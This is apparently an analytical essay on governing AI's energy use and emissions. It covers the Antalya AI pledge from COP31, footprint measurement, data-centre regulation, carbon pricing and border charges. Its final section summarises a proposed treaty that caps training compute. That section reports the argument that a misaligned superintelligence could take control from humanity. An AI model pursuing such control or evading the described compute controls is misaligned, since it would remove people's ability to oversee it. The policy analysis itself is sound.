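At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, the Azerbaijani hosts presented a Declaration on Green Digital Action with ITU's support. ITU counted more than 1,000 endorsements, and BTW Media later reported 75 countries and over 1,170 other bodies. The endorsers recognised the technology sector's growing share of global energy use and emissions but also described digital technology as a crucial tool for climate policy, according to ITU's *Countries and organizations step up Green Digital Action after COP29*.

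Later texts have the same two halves. This probably helps attract support, since a text about footprints alone would offer little to a developing country with hardly any data centres or to a company that sells AI.

France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU founded the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its first members included 11 countries and 37 technology companies. They agreed to work together on research and common ways of measuring AI's environmental impacts, but set no targets for reducing them.

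COP30, in Belém that November, mostly added practical support. Brazil's telecoms regulator, the ITU and UNESCO backed a new AI Climate Institute, which the ITU describes as a way to build technical skills in developing countries. The British trade association techUK reported plans for an open portal with figures on emissions and electronic waste from technology companies and countries.

In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. The Assembly can't bind its members, but the resolution put AI's environmental footprint on the agenda of the world's environment ministries. The climate convention's members had not gone as far. The formal decisions on AI that the Antalya pledge cites concern an initiative to use AI for climate action, not the emissions AI causes.

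Turkey then made AI a priority for COP31. In September 2026 the hosts argued that "we must openly discuss AI's growing energy consumption", as CNA's *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority* (2026) reported. The hosts published the text of a pledge in late October and launched it with the ITU on 16 November.

### What signatories of the Antalya pledge accept

Governments, companies, investors, cities, research institutions and campaign groups can all sign COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. They commit to action in four areas:

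- powering and building AI infrastructure sustainably
- designing, managing or buying AI responsibly over its whole life, including the reuse and recycling of hardware
- supporting the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts
- strengthening finance and technical infrastructure for using AI in climate policy, particularly in developing countries

In each area, the drafters introduced the specific actions with the words "for example by". The examples for infrastructure include a larger share of zero- and low-emission energy, efficient cooling and an appropriate allocation of the cost of new transmission lines. None of the four areas contains a target, baseline or deadline. A signatory that raised the low-emission share of its data centres' power from 40% to 41% would satisfy the first example. Signatories would not have to limit compute either, and in the fourth area they promise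 to help developing countries get more of it.

Signatories also affirm that the pledge's objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations", and that they will pursue them in line with national law, "including on data sharing and disclosure". If a country's law lets companies keep their electricity use secret, the pledge doesn't change that. The clause makes little legal difference to a voluntary pledge, but it probably matters more politically, because a government or company that does very little can point to it when campaigners complain.

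Annex A is a list of tick boxes for states. A government that ticks A1 indicates an interest in progressively asking AI providers to disclose energy and environmental data, using recognised international standards. Under A2, it would start publishing an inventory of its digital sector's energy use and greenhouse gas emissions, with the goal of including AI later. B1, the most demanding item in the sections on measurement and infrastructure, covers progressively requiring AI facilities to run on zero- and low-emission energy. B2 covers guidelines or purchasing rules for data centres and hardware, and a further section deals with skills.

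A government that carried out B1 in full would have a binding clean-power rule in its national law, but ticking the box commits it only to an interest in moving toward one, voluntarily and at its own pace.

The yearly review runs from COP32 in 2027 until 2030. The ITU's Green Digital Action initiative will organise it with the climate convention's technology bodies. In its launch announcement, ITU (2026) promised that annual tracking would ensure "accountability and momentum". The pledge itself is weaker, inviting signatories to take stock of collective progress and to "showcase" it. It gives nobody responsibility for checking whether a particular signatory has met the commitments it ticked, so a company that has done nothing can leave it to others to present their progress.

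### Nine countries and one large technology company

The pledge launched with 90 endorsements, only nine of them from countries, according to the bdnews24 news report *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the largest of the nine countries, and the other eight were small. The United States had stayed away from the conference.

Some reports give a lower figure because they rely on a count from earlier the same day. Mehmet Fatih Kacır, Turkey's industry and technology minister, announced 80 endorsements and 271 concrete commitments as of that morning, according to the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Each endorsement is one government or organisation signing up. The commitments are presumably the boxes that signatories ticked in their annexes, an average of between three and four each. Since a signatory can tick a box to express an interest, 271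 commitments may mean far fewer than 271 changes in practice. Neither Turkey nor the ITU appears to have announced a higher total since the launch, though the pledge remains open until COP32.

Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign the pledge. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Amazon declined to comment but pointed to its new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If Amazon met that target while tripling its electricity use, its emissions from electricity would be 5% higher than in 2019.

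The voluntary format doesn't explain why so few governments joined the AI pledge. Turkey's other big initiative at COP31, a voluntary pledge to raise electricity to 35% of final energy use by 2035, had the support of 90 countries by 18 November according to Beyond Fossil Fuels' *COP31* (2026), or around 80 according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Even the Baku declaration, which covered many of the same topics as the AI pledge, attracted 75. Timing may be part of the reason, since governments had less than three weeks to consider the AI text before the launch, while the electrification pledge had been public since at least September. More governments may sign the AI pledge by COP32.

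Governments that hope to attract data centres may also be wary of promising how they will power them. Turkey wants at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity coming from low-carbon sources through long-term purchase contracts, Kacır said at the launch. One gigawatt running at full load all year uses about 8.8 TWh, so Turkey could meet the target and still get up to 3.5 TWh a year from coal and gas. Outsiders can at least check whether Turkey reaches 60% by 2030, whereas the pledge does not commit signatories to anything as definite.

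The countries that joined have very little of the world's AI compute. Even South Korea had no publicly identified large AI cluster in 2025, and neither the United States nor China signed. Alibaba did sign, which brings in part of China's compute, and *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* reports that the ITU is still in talks with the major technology companies. But an approach that accepts weak promises so that everyone will take part needs far more participants than this.

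### How to measure an AI system's footprint

Disclosed figures are comparable only if everyone measures the same way. The pledge's drafters refer signatories to ITU-T L.1801, which dates from February 2026 and which ITU describes as the first set of international guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint. Like other ITU standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

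Assessors usually measure a full footprint with a life-cycle assessment, which an older ITU standard, L.1410, sets out for digital equipment and services. The assessor chooses a unit, such as one answered request, and decides which stages to include. A complete assessment of an AI system would cover making the chips, constructing the data centre, training the model, running it for users, and disposing of the equipment. If several services share machines, the assessor must divide the total among them, for instance in proportion to the computing time each used.

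A hypothetical model answers 100 billion requests before its owner retires it. Training used 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, and each request uses 0.3 watt-hours including cooling, or 30 GWh in all. The grid emits 350 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing the model's share of the hardware emits 5,000 tonnes of CO2, and emissions from disposal are small enough to ignore.

| Stage | Electricity | CO2 | CO2 per request |
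|---|---|---|---|
| Making the hardware (share) | not counted separately | 5,000 tonnes | 0.05 g |
| Training | 50 GWh | 17,500 tonnes | 0.175 g |
| Answering requests | 30 GWh | 10,500 tonnes | 0.105 g |
| Total | 80 GWh | 33,000 tonnes | 0.33 g |

The owner could truthfully publish 0.105 grams per request by counting only the last stage, or 0.33 grams by counting all of them. If it also counted clean-power certificates in place of the local grid, it could lower the figure to 0.05 grams without changing anything in the building. A common standard therefore helps mostly by narrowing the choice of what to include. It can't supply the inputs, and outsiders usually can't find out how much electricity a training run used or how many requests a model answered.

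Figures per request are also a poor measure of climate impact on their own. If the owner halved the emissions from each request and users made three times as many requests, total emissions from answering them would rise by half.

A government also can't add up the footprints of AI systems to get a national total. In the example, the chips might be made in Taiwan, the model trained in Texas and the requests run in Ireland. A life-cycle assessment combines these emissions into one figure for the system, while the climate convention's members count emissions on their own territory. To use A1 disclosures for the national inventory in A2, a government would need companies to break down their figures by stage and location.

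### Compute in national climate plans

National inventories have no line for data centres, and they divide digital technology's emissions among several sectors, such as energy, industrial processes and waste. National climate plans do little to fill this gap. ITU's *How can climate pledges capture digital impact?* describes a review of 53 plans submitted between January and September 2025. Nearly 90% mentioned digital technology, and about a fifth of those mentioned AI, as a tool for tasks such as forecasting and monitoring land use. Only a few explicitly acknowledged the digital sector itself.

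*People, Planet, Progress* proposes that governments agree on standard measures of AI-related emissions, include data centres and AI compute in their national climate plans, and report the results under the Paris Agreement. The global stocktake would then add estimates for data infrastructure worldwide and projections of how AI might affect energy demand. The essay suggests that this could build support for compulsory disclosure by companies and for efficiency standards for data centres and chips. It also recommends using government purchasing and climate finance to favour efficient computing, including in poorer countries.

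The national calculation is simple once a government has the data. If a country's data centres used 10 TWh on a grid emitting 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would report 3.5 million tonnes. Its electricity emissions already include that amount, so the national total would not change. Separating AI from email and video in the same buildings is harder, so governments would probably have to start with data centres as a whole.

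The absence of the United States weakens this proposal less than it would weaken a cap, because a stocktake could include outside estimates of US emissions, such as the Harvard team's.

The filing schedule is a bigger problem. By 18 November 2026, 167 countries had filed their new national plans, according to a draft text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The next round is due in 2030, when the IEA expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity as in 2025. Countries may strengthen a plan earlier, but few are likely to reopen one just to add data centres. They also file progress reports every two years, but the next are due on 31 December 2026, which is too soon to add much, and the ones after that are due at the end of 2028, after the stocktake has finished. Outside estimates are therefore the realistic option for the 2028 stocktake.

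COP31 did not bring the proposal any closer. Its members failed to agree on a main political text, the "Antalya pact", which would have been the most prominent place for a statement on data centres. The draft of 19 November opens with 13 paragraphs on global progress, none of which mentions AI. Carbon Brief sorts the results of the negotiations under 18 headings, from finance to gender, and neither AI nor data centres is among them. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) counts seven decisions on technology, the most significant of which concerned who would host the Climate Technology Centre. One of these decisions could mention AI's energy use in passing, but the negotiators clearly reached no notable agreement on data centres. The Antalya AI Pledge is not a decision of the conference.

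Two other failures in Antalya affect the prospects for formal reporting. Members could not agree on guidance on the content of national climate plans, which is where a common rule on data centres would naturally belong, and the item moves automatically to their next session. Some developing countries also objected to mentioning voluntary initiatives in the main text, according to unnamed sources cited by Chatterjee and Kung, whose publisher, Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries. That dispute concerned a Brazilian roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but if those countries apply the same principle to the AI pledge, they will keep it out of future decisions too, and it will have to grow outside the formal process.

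### A compute emissions authority

A separate organisation could publish figures without waiting for consensus at a COP. In *What the Paris Agreement teaches us about governing AI’s carbon footprint*, Hernandez proposes a Compute Emissions Transparency Authority that would track, verify and disclose the emissions of large AI facilities. Its main addition to the Antalya pledge would be verification. Hernandez hopes that its figures would later provide a basis for restraint.

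Hernandez models the authority on the climate convention and also compares it to the IEA, which is a much smaller body. The IEA collects national energy statistics from its members, just over 30 countries, and doesn't audit individual buildings. Hernandez wants countries to keep control of how they power themselves while sharing "enforcement structures at the top", but doesn't explain who would pay for the authority or how its staff would get into a private data centre. Under the proposal, the authority would also report on carbon capture and storage, which Hernandez has worked to promote.

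A more modest version could start by extending the Harvard team's method to large sites in other countries, which would not require any right of inspection. This would be cheap, and it would put some pressure on companies to release their own figures when an estimate made them look worse than they were. It would not provide the verification Hernandez wants.

### Whether weak promises help

Critics of the Antalya pledge mostly want the same information as its supporters, but they don't expect companies to volunteer it. In the World Resources Institute statement *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky, the institute's chief data and AI officer, welcomed the pledge's direction and its support for developing countries, provided that real money follows. But Tachovsky argued that it lacked the accountability mechanisms to change what countries and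 technology companies do, and that it left out a role for local communities and safeguards on water and air quality. The institute wants clean power for data centres, compulsory disclosure of energy and water use, and a rule that companies pay for their own grid upgrades.

The pledge contains weaker versions of some of this, since its examples include water efficiency and the allocation of grid costs. The disagreement is mainly over whether commitments should be compulsory. Kacır presented the voluntary format as a strength because it allows for each country's circumstances and capacities, and the ITU calls the launch the beginning of a longer process. Tachovsky was partly open to that view, describing the first review at COP32 as a chance to move to "real accountability".

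Beyond Fossil Fuels, a European campaign coalition, is more hostile. It argued that the pledge had too few safeguards against data centres' energy consumption and dependence on fossil fuels, and risked giving big technology companies a green stamp of approval, as Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor* (2026) reported. If this were right, the pledge could be worse than none, because a company could use its signature to resist stricter rules.

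The list of signatories is some evidence against the worry that companies will use the pledge to look green. A pledge that brings good publicity and no obligations ought to attract companies that want to do this, yet Alibaba was the only large one to sign. The American companies may have thought that signing would annoy the Trump administration, that it would lead to requests for figures they prefer to keep private, or that it would do nothing for their image. In any of these cases, the pledge is not yet doing much to make them look green. But their absence also weakens the case made by the pledge's supporters, because if these companies won't accept a promise this undemanding, there is little reason to expect them to disclose more later without a law that requires it.

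The supporters' strongest reply is that the measurement work is useful whoever signs. A regulator that wanted to compel disclosure would need a standard like L.1801, and a government that wanted to cap emissions would need an inventory like the one in A2. Neither the standard nor the inventory depends on Google or on a consensus at the next COP. This is a good argument for funding standards and inventories but a weaker one for the pledge, because the ITU published L.1801 nine months before the launch.

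Many campaigners do not want to wait for better figures. The coalition Beyond Fossil Fuels announced in *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) that communities in many European countries would protest on 6 and 7 November for an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. A moratorium would apply to all companies, including those that had made no voluntary pledge.

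## The case for binding limits on the power and carbon of data centres

Campaigners want binding limits because they think voluntary climate promises have a poor record. Governments agreed at COP28 in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, and three years later Beyond Fossil Fuels was still asking for a credible plan to do it. The campaigners see less time for delay with data centres, because a gas plant built to supply one can run for decades. A rule taking effect in 2030 will come too late for much of what companies build before then. They therefore want to allow data centres to expand only when there is clean power to supply them.

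### Proposals for a pause

Turki (2026), in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*, reports that more than 100 groups are behind the November protests, which are planned in at least nine European capitals. Their joint campaign, Stop Dirty Data Centres (2026), wants local, national and European moratoria until the public has decided democratically what data centres are needed for.

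The campaign's main target is the European Commission's plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe*, Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should first show how much capacity Europe needs and who would benefit. They say it should also show how the new data centres would fit within legally binding climate commitments, add renewable power instead of competing for it, and avoid raising household bills.

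The best evidence for binding limits comes from Ireland, where electricity demand from data centres grew by 412% between 2015 and 2024 while all other demand grew by 2.8%. Between 2017 and 2023, the increase in data-centre demand was larger than the increase in Ireland's wind generation. But Ireland is an extreme case. Data centres used 23% of its electricity in 2025, whereas the IEA expects them to use a little over 3% of the EU's in 2030.

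Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Big tech/big threat* (2026) estimates that the Commission's plan could add 238.8 TWh of electricity demand, about as much as Spain uses, and 205 million tonnes of CO2 if half the new capacity ran on gas. Both figures look high. EU data centres used about 68 TWh in 2024, so tripling their capacity would add only 136 TWh unless the new sites used much more of their capacity than existing ones. Generating half of the 238.8 TWh from gas, at 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 48 million tonnes a year, so the 205 million tonnes makes sense only as a total over several years.

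Other groups have also called for a pause. Friends of the Earth's *Stop data centres draining our precious resources*, a British petition with more than 50,000 signatures, calls for one until the government has a plan for how many data centres the country needs, rules on their energy and water use, a way to limit their effects on climate and nature, and public reporting. A government could meet those conditions within a couple of years if it wanted to. The European campaign's pause could easily become permanent, because it is harder to say when the public would have decided what data centres are for. Greenpeace Australia Pacific wants a moratorium on approvals in Australia, and American groups called for a national one in December 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Environmental groups call for national moratorium on AI data centers* (2025).

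A pause in Europe alone would do little to reduce world demand. The IEA expects EU data centres to use 114 TWh in 2030, up 46 TWh from 2024. That rise is less than a tenth of the increase it projects worldwide. American opposition could matter more. Turki cites Data Center Watch's count of more than $300 billion in projects that local groups in the United States have blocked or delayed since the start of 2025, though some of the delayed projects will presumably go ahead, there or elsewhere.

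The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large American environmental group, would let data centre construction continue under conditions. Its paper *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails* recommends that new data centres bring additional clean power, connect where the grid has spare capacity, and pay for the upgrades they cause. Developers would also have to commit financially to the demand they forecast, so that the public doesn't pay for power plants that turn out to be unneeded. NRDC cites 115 projects, built or planned, with 114 gigawatts of on-site gas generation for data centres, nearly 90% of it in the United States. The IEA expects at most 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, so NRDC is probably right that much of this demand is speculative.

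### Rules in force and what they have achieved

*Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) points out that international frameworks on AI and energy are mostly voluntary. Binding rules exist at national and EU level, and an international agreement could copy them.

Under EU law, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their electricity use, water use and share of renewable power. The first results covered only about 36% of the expected data centres, and about one in six in Ireland, according to Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*. The foundation knew of no penalty for failing to report. Some of the reported figures were impossible, showing computers using more electricity than the whole building they were in, according to Techzine's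 *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

The public can't check the figures for individual sites because the law keeps them confidential. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the confidentiality clause closely matched wording proposed by Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE. Thirty-five members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to remove the clause.

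In September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme for the same data centres, with labels from 2027. The grades run from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), required a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.15 or less for an A in energy and allowed up to 1.35 for a C. A data centre that improved from 1.35 to 1.15 would use 15% less electricity for the same computing. Data centres' worldwide electricity consumption grew by 17% in 2025, so the same improvement in every data centre would offset about one year of growth.

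A label also doesn't require anyone to improve. The European Commission plans to propose compulsory minimum standards in the second quarter of 2027 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes them for now because there have not yet been several rounds of reliable reporting. That is a reasonable objection to setting a precise standard now, but it would be more persuasive if more operators had reported when the law required it.

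Germany has gone further than the EU. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 required data centres above 300 kilowatts to cover half their electricity use with renewables from 2024, and all of it from 2027. In November 2026, however, the German parliament was preparing to vote on relaxing the act. Even when national rules bind companies, a government worried about losing investment can weaken them.

China regulates both the efficiency of data centres and their sources of power. A government action plan of July 2024 set a maximum power usage effectiveness (total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use) of 1.25 for new large data centres, and 1.2 for those in the national computing hubs. New sites in the hubs are also supposed to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewables, but they can meet this requirement by buying green certificates. The efficiency limits are demanding,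 since the national average was a little under 1.5 in 2024, but they do not cap the number of data centres companies can build.

Ireland and Singapore have restricted the growth of data centres directly. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer connections only to data centres that met strict criteria. This worked as a moratorium, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, although the CRU never called it one. Data centres' electricity use still rose, by 10% in 2025 alone, because sites with existing contracts continued to fill up. The CRU cites a forecast that demand already under contract will raise their use from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034. A pause on new connections therefore takes years to have much effect.

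The CRU replaced the criteria in December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains that a new data centre with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts, must provide on-demand power generation on or near its site. It must also support new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual electricity use, though not from its first day of operation.

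Generators that can run on demand usually burn gas. Seventeen planned Irish data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). Three environmental groups have challenged the policy in the High Court because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels. The CRU's lawyers replied that the regulator's main job is to keep the electricity supply secure, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). The policy protects the grid but may raise emissions.

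Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which grew from almost no data centres in 2021 to several hundred megawatts a few years later. Singapore generates most of its electricity from gas, at about 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, while Malaysia burns a lot of coal and emits at least 600. Some of those developers would have chosen Johor anyway for its cheap land, but the pause probably increased emissions from those it drove there.

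### Designs for an international agreement

An international agreement could require clean power, put a price on carbon, or cap each country's data-centre electricity.

| Design | Who would be bound | Treatment of poorer states | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly clean power | Data-centre operators above a certain size | Later deadlines or lower percentages | Payment for each unmatched megawatt-hour |
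| Carbon price | Power stations, including those on site | A lower minimum price | Fine for each tonne, plus the unpaid charge |
| National electricity cap | Governments, which issue permits to operators | A negotiated share of the total | Smaller share in the next period |

**Hourly clean power.** Beyond Fossil Fuels (2025) wants new data centres to use additional renewable power from the same grid, generated in the same hour as they consume it. Most companies match their consumption to renewable generation over a whole year. If a data centre draws a steady 80 megawatts, it uses 1,920 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner might pay for a solar farm that produces the same amount each day, all within ten daylight hours. The site then counts as 100% renewable over the year, but the solar farm covers only 800 of the 1,920 megawatt-hours (42%) in the hours when they are used, and other power stations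 supply the rest.

The surplus solar power can replace coal or gas elsewhere on the grid during the day. But this benefit shrinks as more solar farms produce at the same time, and it doesn't help a grid that is short of power at night. An hourly rule would push operators to buy a mixture of wind, solar and batteries, or to move flexible work to sunny hours. The EU will apply such a rule to producers of renewable hydrogen from 2030, so the idea has a legal precedent.

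In the first EU reporting round, annual certificates backed about 70% of the renewable power that data centres claimed, and long-term contracts with particular generators backed only 29%. A rule requiring data centres to match their electricity use with renewable power every hour would therefore be a big change. The last few percent would be the most expensive to match, because they require enough storage for a dark, windless week, so a 90% requirement might achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

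An agreement could set a minimum carbon price and let each government keep the money, which avoids an argument over how to divide a fixed total. International Monetary Fund staff proposed a version of this for whole economies in 2021, with minimum prices of $75, $50 and $25 a tonne depending on a country's income. The EU already puts a price on carbon by requiring power stations to hand in an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit. Those that fall short pay a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still owe the missing allowances.

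A **national cap** is the only one of these designs that directly limits growth, and it would be the hardest to negotiate. If governments agreed on a world total of 1,000 TWh in 2030 and divided it equally among the world's people, each person's share would be about 122 kilowatt-hours. The United States would get about 42 TWh, at most about a fifth of what its data centres use now, while India would get nearly 180 TWh, far more than it could use soon. Dividing the total in proportion to current use would give the United States about half of it and leave most of Africa with almost nothing. Tradable permits would ease the problem by letting the United States buy unused shares, but American companies would then pay other countries for permission to run data centres at home.

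Fines on companies work only if their own government collects them. An agreement based on clean power or a carbon price would also need a penalty for states that ignored their obligations, and trade measures are the usual proposal.

### What a carbon price would cost a 100-megawatt site

A 100-megawatt data centre that runs at 80% load uses about 700 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. If generating that electricity emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the site is responsible for about 280,000 tonnes a year. EU allowances have mostly traded between €60 and €90 a tonne since 2024. At €80, these emissions would cost €22.4 million a year, or 3.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour.

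In round but realistic figures, an AI data centre of this size might cost €4 billion, with €1 billion for the building and its electrical equipment and €3 billion for chips, servers and networking. If the building lasts 20 years, the computers last five, and investors require an 8% return, the annual cost is about €850 million, made up of €100 million for the building and €750 million for the computers. The carbon price would add only 2.6% to that. It would have to be about €300 a tonne to add 10%.

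The charge is much larger relative to the electricity bill. If the site pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas power, a carbon price of €80 a tonne raises the bill by 40%, to 11.2 cents, which could easily change where the power comes from. Wind power with batteries at 10 cents would then be cheaper than gas.

A carbon price at this level would affect developers' choice of power source more than their speed of building, and it would change that choice only where clean power was available quickly. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a 40% rise in the electricity price would cost a 100-megawatt American site about as much over its life as a four-month delay. A developer that could get gas turbines a year sooner than a connection to clean power would therefore buy the turbines and pay for the carbon. The price would have more effect on ordinary data centres, whose computers are cheaper,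 but would hardly change how much computing AI companies do.

European sites already pay most of this cost through their electricity bills, because power stations pass on the price of allowances. The EU also limits the total number of allowances. If a new data centre causes a gas plant to burn more gas, the plant must buy allowances that another power station or factory could have used, so total emissions under the system should rise by much less than the plant's emissions do. Campaigners' estimates of additional CO2 in Europe mostly leave this out. The campaigners could fairly reply that everyone else then pays more for allowances, and that governments might respond to high prices by issuing more of them.

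### Carbon leakage

Strict rules in some countries can move emissions to others, as they probably did in Singapore. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. If our 100-megawatt site moved from an average European grid, at about 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, to one at 600 grams, emissions would fall by 140,000 tonnes in Europe and rise by 420,000 tonnes elsewhere, a leakage rate of 300%. If it moved to Quebec's hydropower grid instead, there would be almost no leakage.

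Data centres are in some ways easier to relocate than steelworks. A company can train a model anywhere with power and chips, and users barely notice if an answer comes from the next country. However, companies need fast connections, permission to import chips, and sometimes a site that complies with data-protection law. The Carnegie figures imply that a moratorium would cause much more leakage than a carbon price. A three-year pause like Singapore's would cost a developer that waited it out roughly $1.6 billion per 100-megawatt site, while the carbon price in the example would cost less than $200 million over the site's life.

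The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, has warned big technology companies to align their data centres with Europe's climate goals or stay away, according to The Next Web's *EU tells Big Tech to align AI data centres with climate goals*. If the companies stay away but keep selling to Europeans, the EU will keep emissions down within its borders but have little influence over how the data centres that serve them are powered.

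### Border charges on computing

A border carbon charge is meant to remove the advantage of producing in a country with looser rules. The EU's version has applied to imports of steel, cement and several other goods since January 2026. Making a tonne of steel in a traditional blast furnace emits about two tonnes of CO2. At a carbon price of €80 a tonne, the full charge on that steel would be €160, about a quarter of its value, but the EU will not apply the charge in full until 2034. Importers can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid.

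A carbon charge on imports is much harder to apply to computing than to steel. Customs officers can weigh steel and ask which mill it came from. An AI model's answer arrives as data, and the company may have produced it in any of a dozen countries, on a grid whose emissions change from hour to hour. The importer would also have to decide how much of the emissions from training the model to count. In the earlier example, the choice of which stages to include changed the model's footprint per request threefold.

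At €80 a tonne, the charge per request would be less than three-thousandths of a cent even at the higher figure of 0.33 grams, and all 100 billion of that model's requests would bring in €2.6 million. Trade rules are another difficulty, because from 1998 members of the World Trade Organization repeatedly renewed a promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

Governments collect sales tax on digital services from foreign companies, so they can tax imports that never pass through a port. But a carbon charge is harder to calculate, because it depends on which power station was running, while sales tax depends on an invoice price that both buyer and seller know. The most workable version would probably bill each large cloud company once a year, based on its total emissions and the share of its sales made in the EU, rather than charge for each request. The EU could assume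 that the power came from coal unless the company proved otherwise. This would be manageable because there are so few large cloud companies, but it would miss computing hidden inside other imports, such as a car that engineers abroad designed with AI.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to avoid the measurement problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. The tariff doesn't depend on the carbon in each product, so nobody has to measure that carbon. It is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also restricted trade with non-members.

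Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joined the club only if doing so left it better off. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable, because each region preferred to let the others pay for the cuts. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a large club, because the tariff would cost many regions less than the emissions cuts.

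The arithmetic for data centres looks favourable at first. American data centres probably emit about 80 million tonnes of CO2 a year, so a carbon price of €80 a tonne would cost their operators about €6 billion, which the US government would keep. The EU imported about €335 billion of American goods in 2024, so a 3% tariff on them would raise around €10 billion, and American exporters and European buyers would share the cost.

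But Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. The United States almost certainly would. The EU sold it about €530 billion of goods in 2024, far more than it bought, so European exporters would have more to lose from a matching tariff. A tariff on all trade is also a heavy penalty for an agreement that covers less than half a percent of energy-related emissions, and European governments would struggle to defend it at home. A club that covers data centres through a general carbon price, like the one Nordhaus proposed, is more plausible than one for data centres alone.

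## The case for limiting computing power itself for safety

Some researchers think AI threatens to kill everyone, and they want to limit compute to stop companies from building AI that people can't control. They would regard any fall in emissions as a side benefit. If they are right about the threat, penalties that seem too heavy for a climate rule would be much easier to justify.

The most detailed treaty text for this purpose is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They argue that developers can't yet give an AI system reliable goals, and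 that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently take control from humanity. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting computing power instead because it is measurable and because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

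### What the draft treaty would require

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is very low. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would pass it in under three hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

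People could keep using models that predate the agreement. A ban on using them would be unenforceable anyway, because developers have published many of them for anyone to download. But developers could also keep improving them through further training, known as post-training. The draft therefore bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including for these older models.

Before a run that needs approval, the developer must report its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical staff can examine the model during training and order a pause if its behaviour worries them. They can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

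Limits on training would achieve little if companies could train in secret, so the draft also controls the chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, must keep them in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, which makes cheating on an undeclared cluster possible but very slow. An owner could try to train faster by linking several small clusters, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they have fast connections or work on the same job.

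Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared buildings. They would then update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

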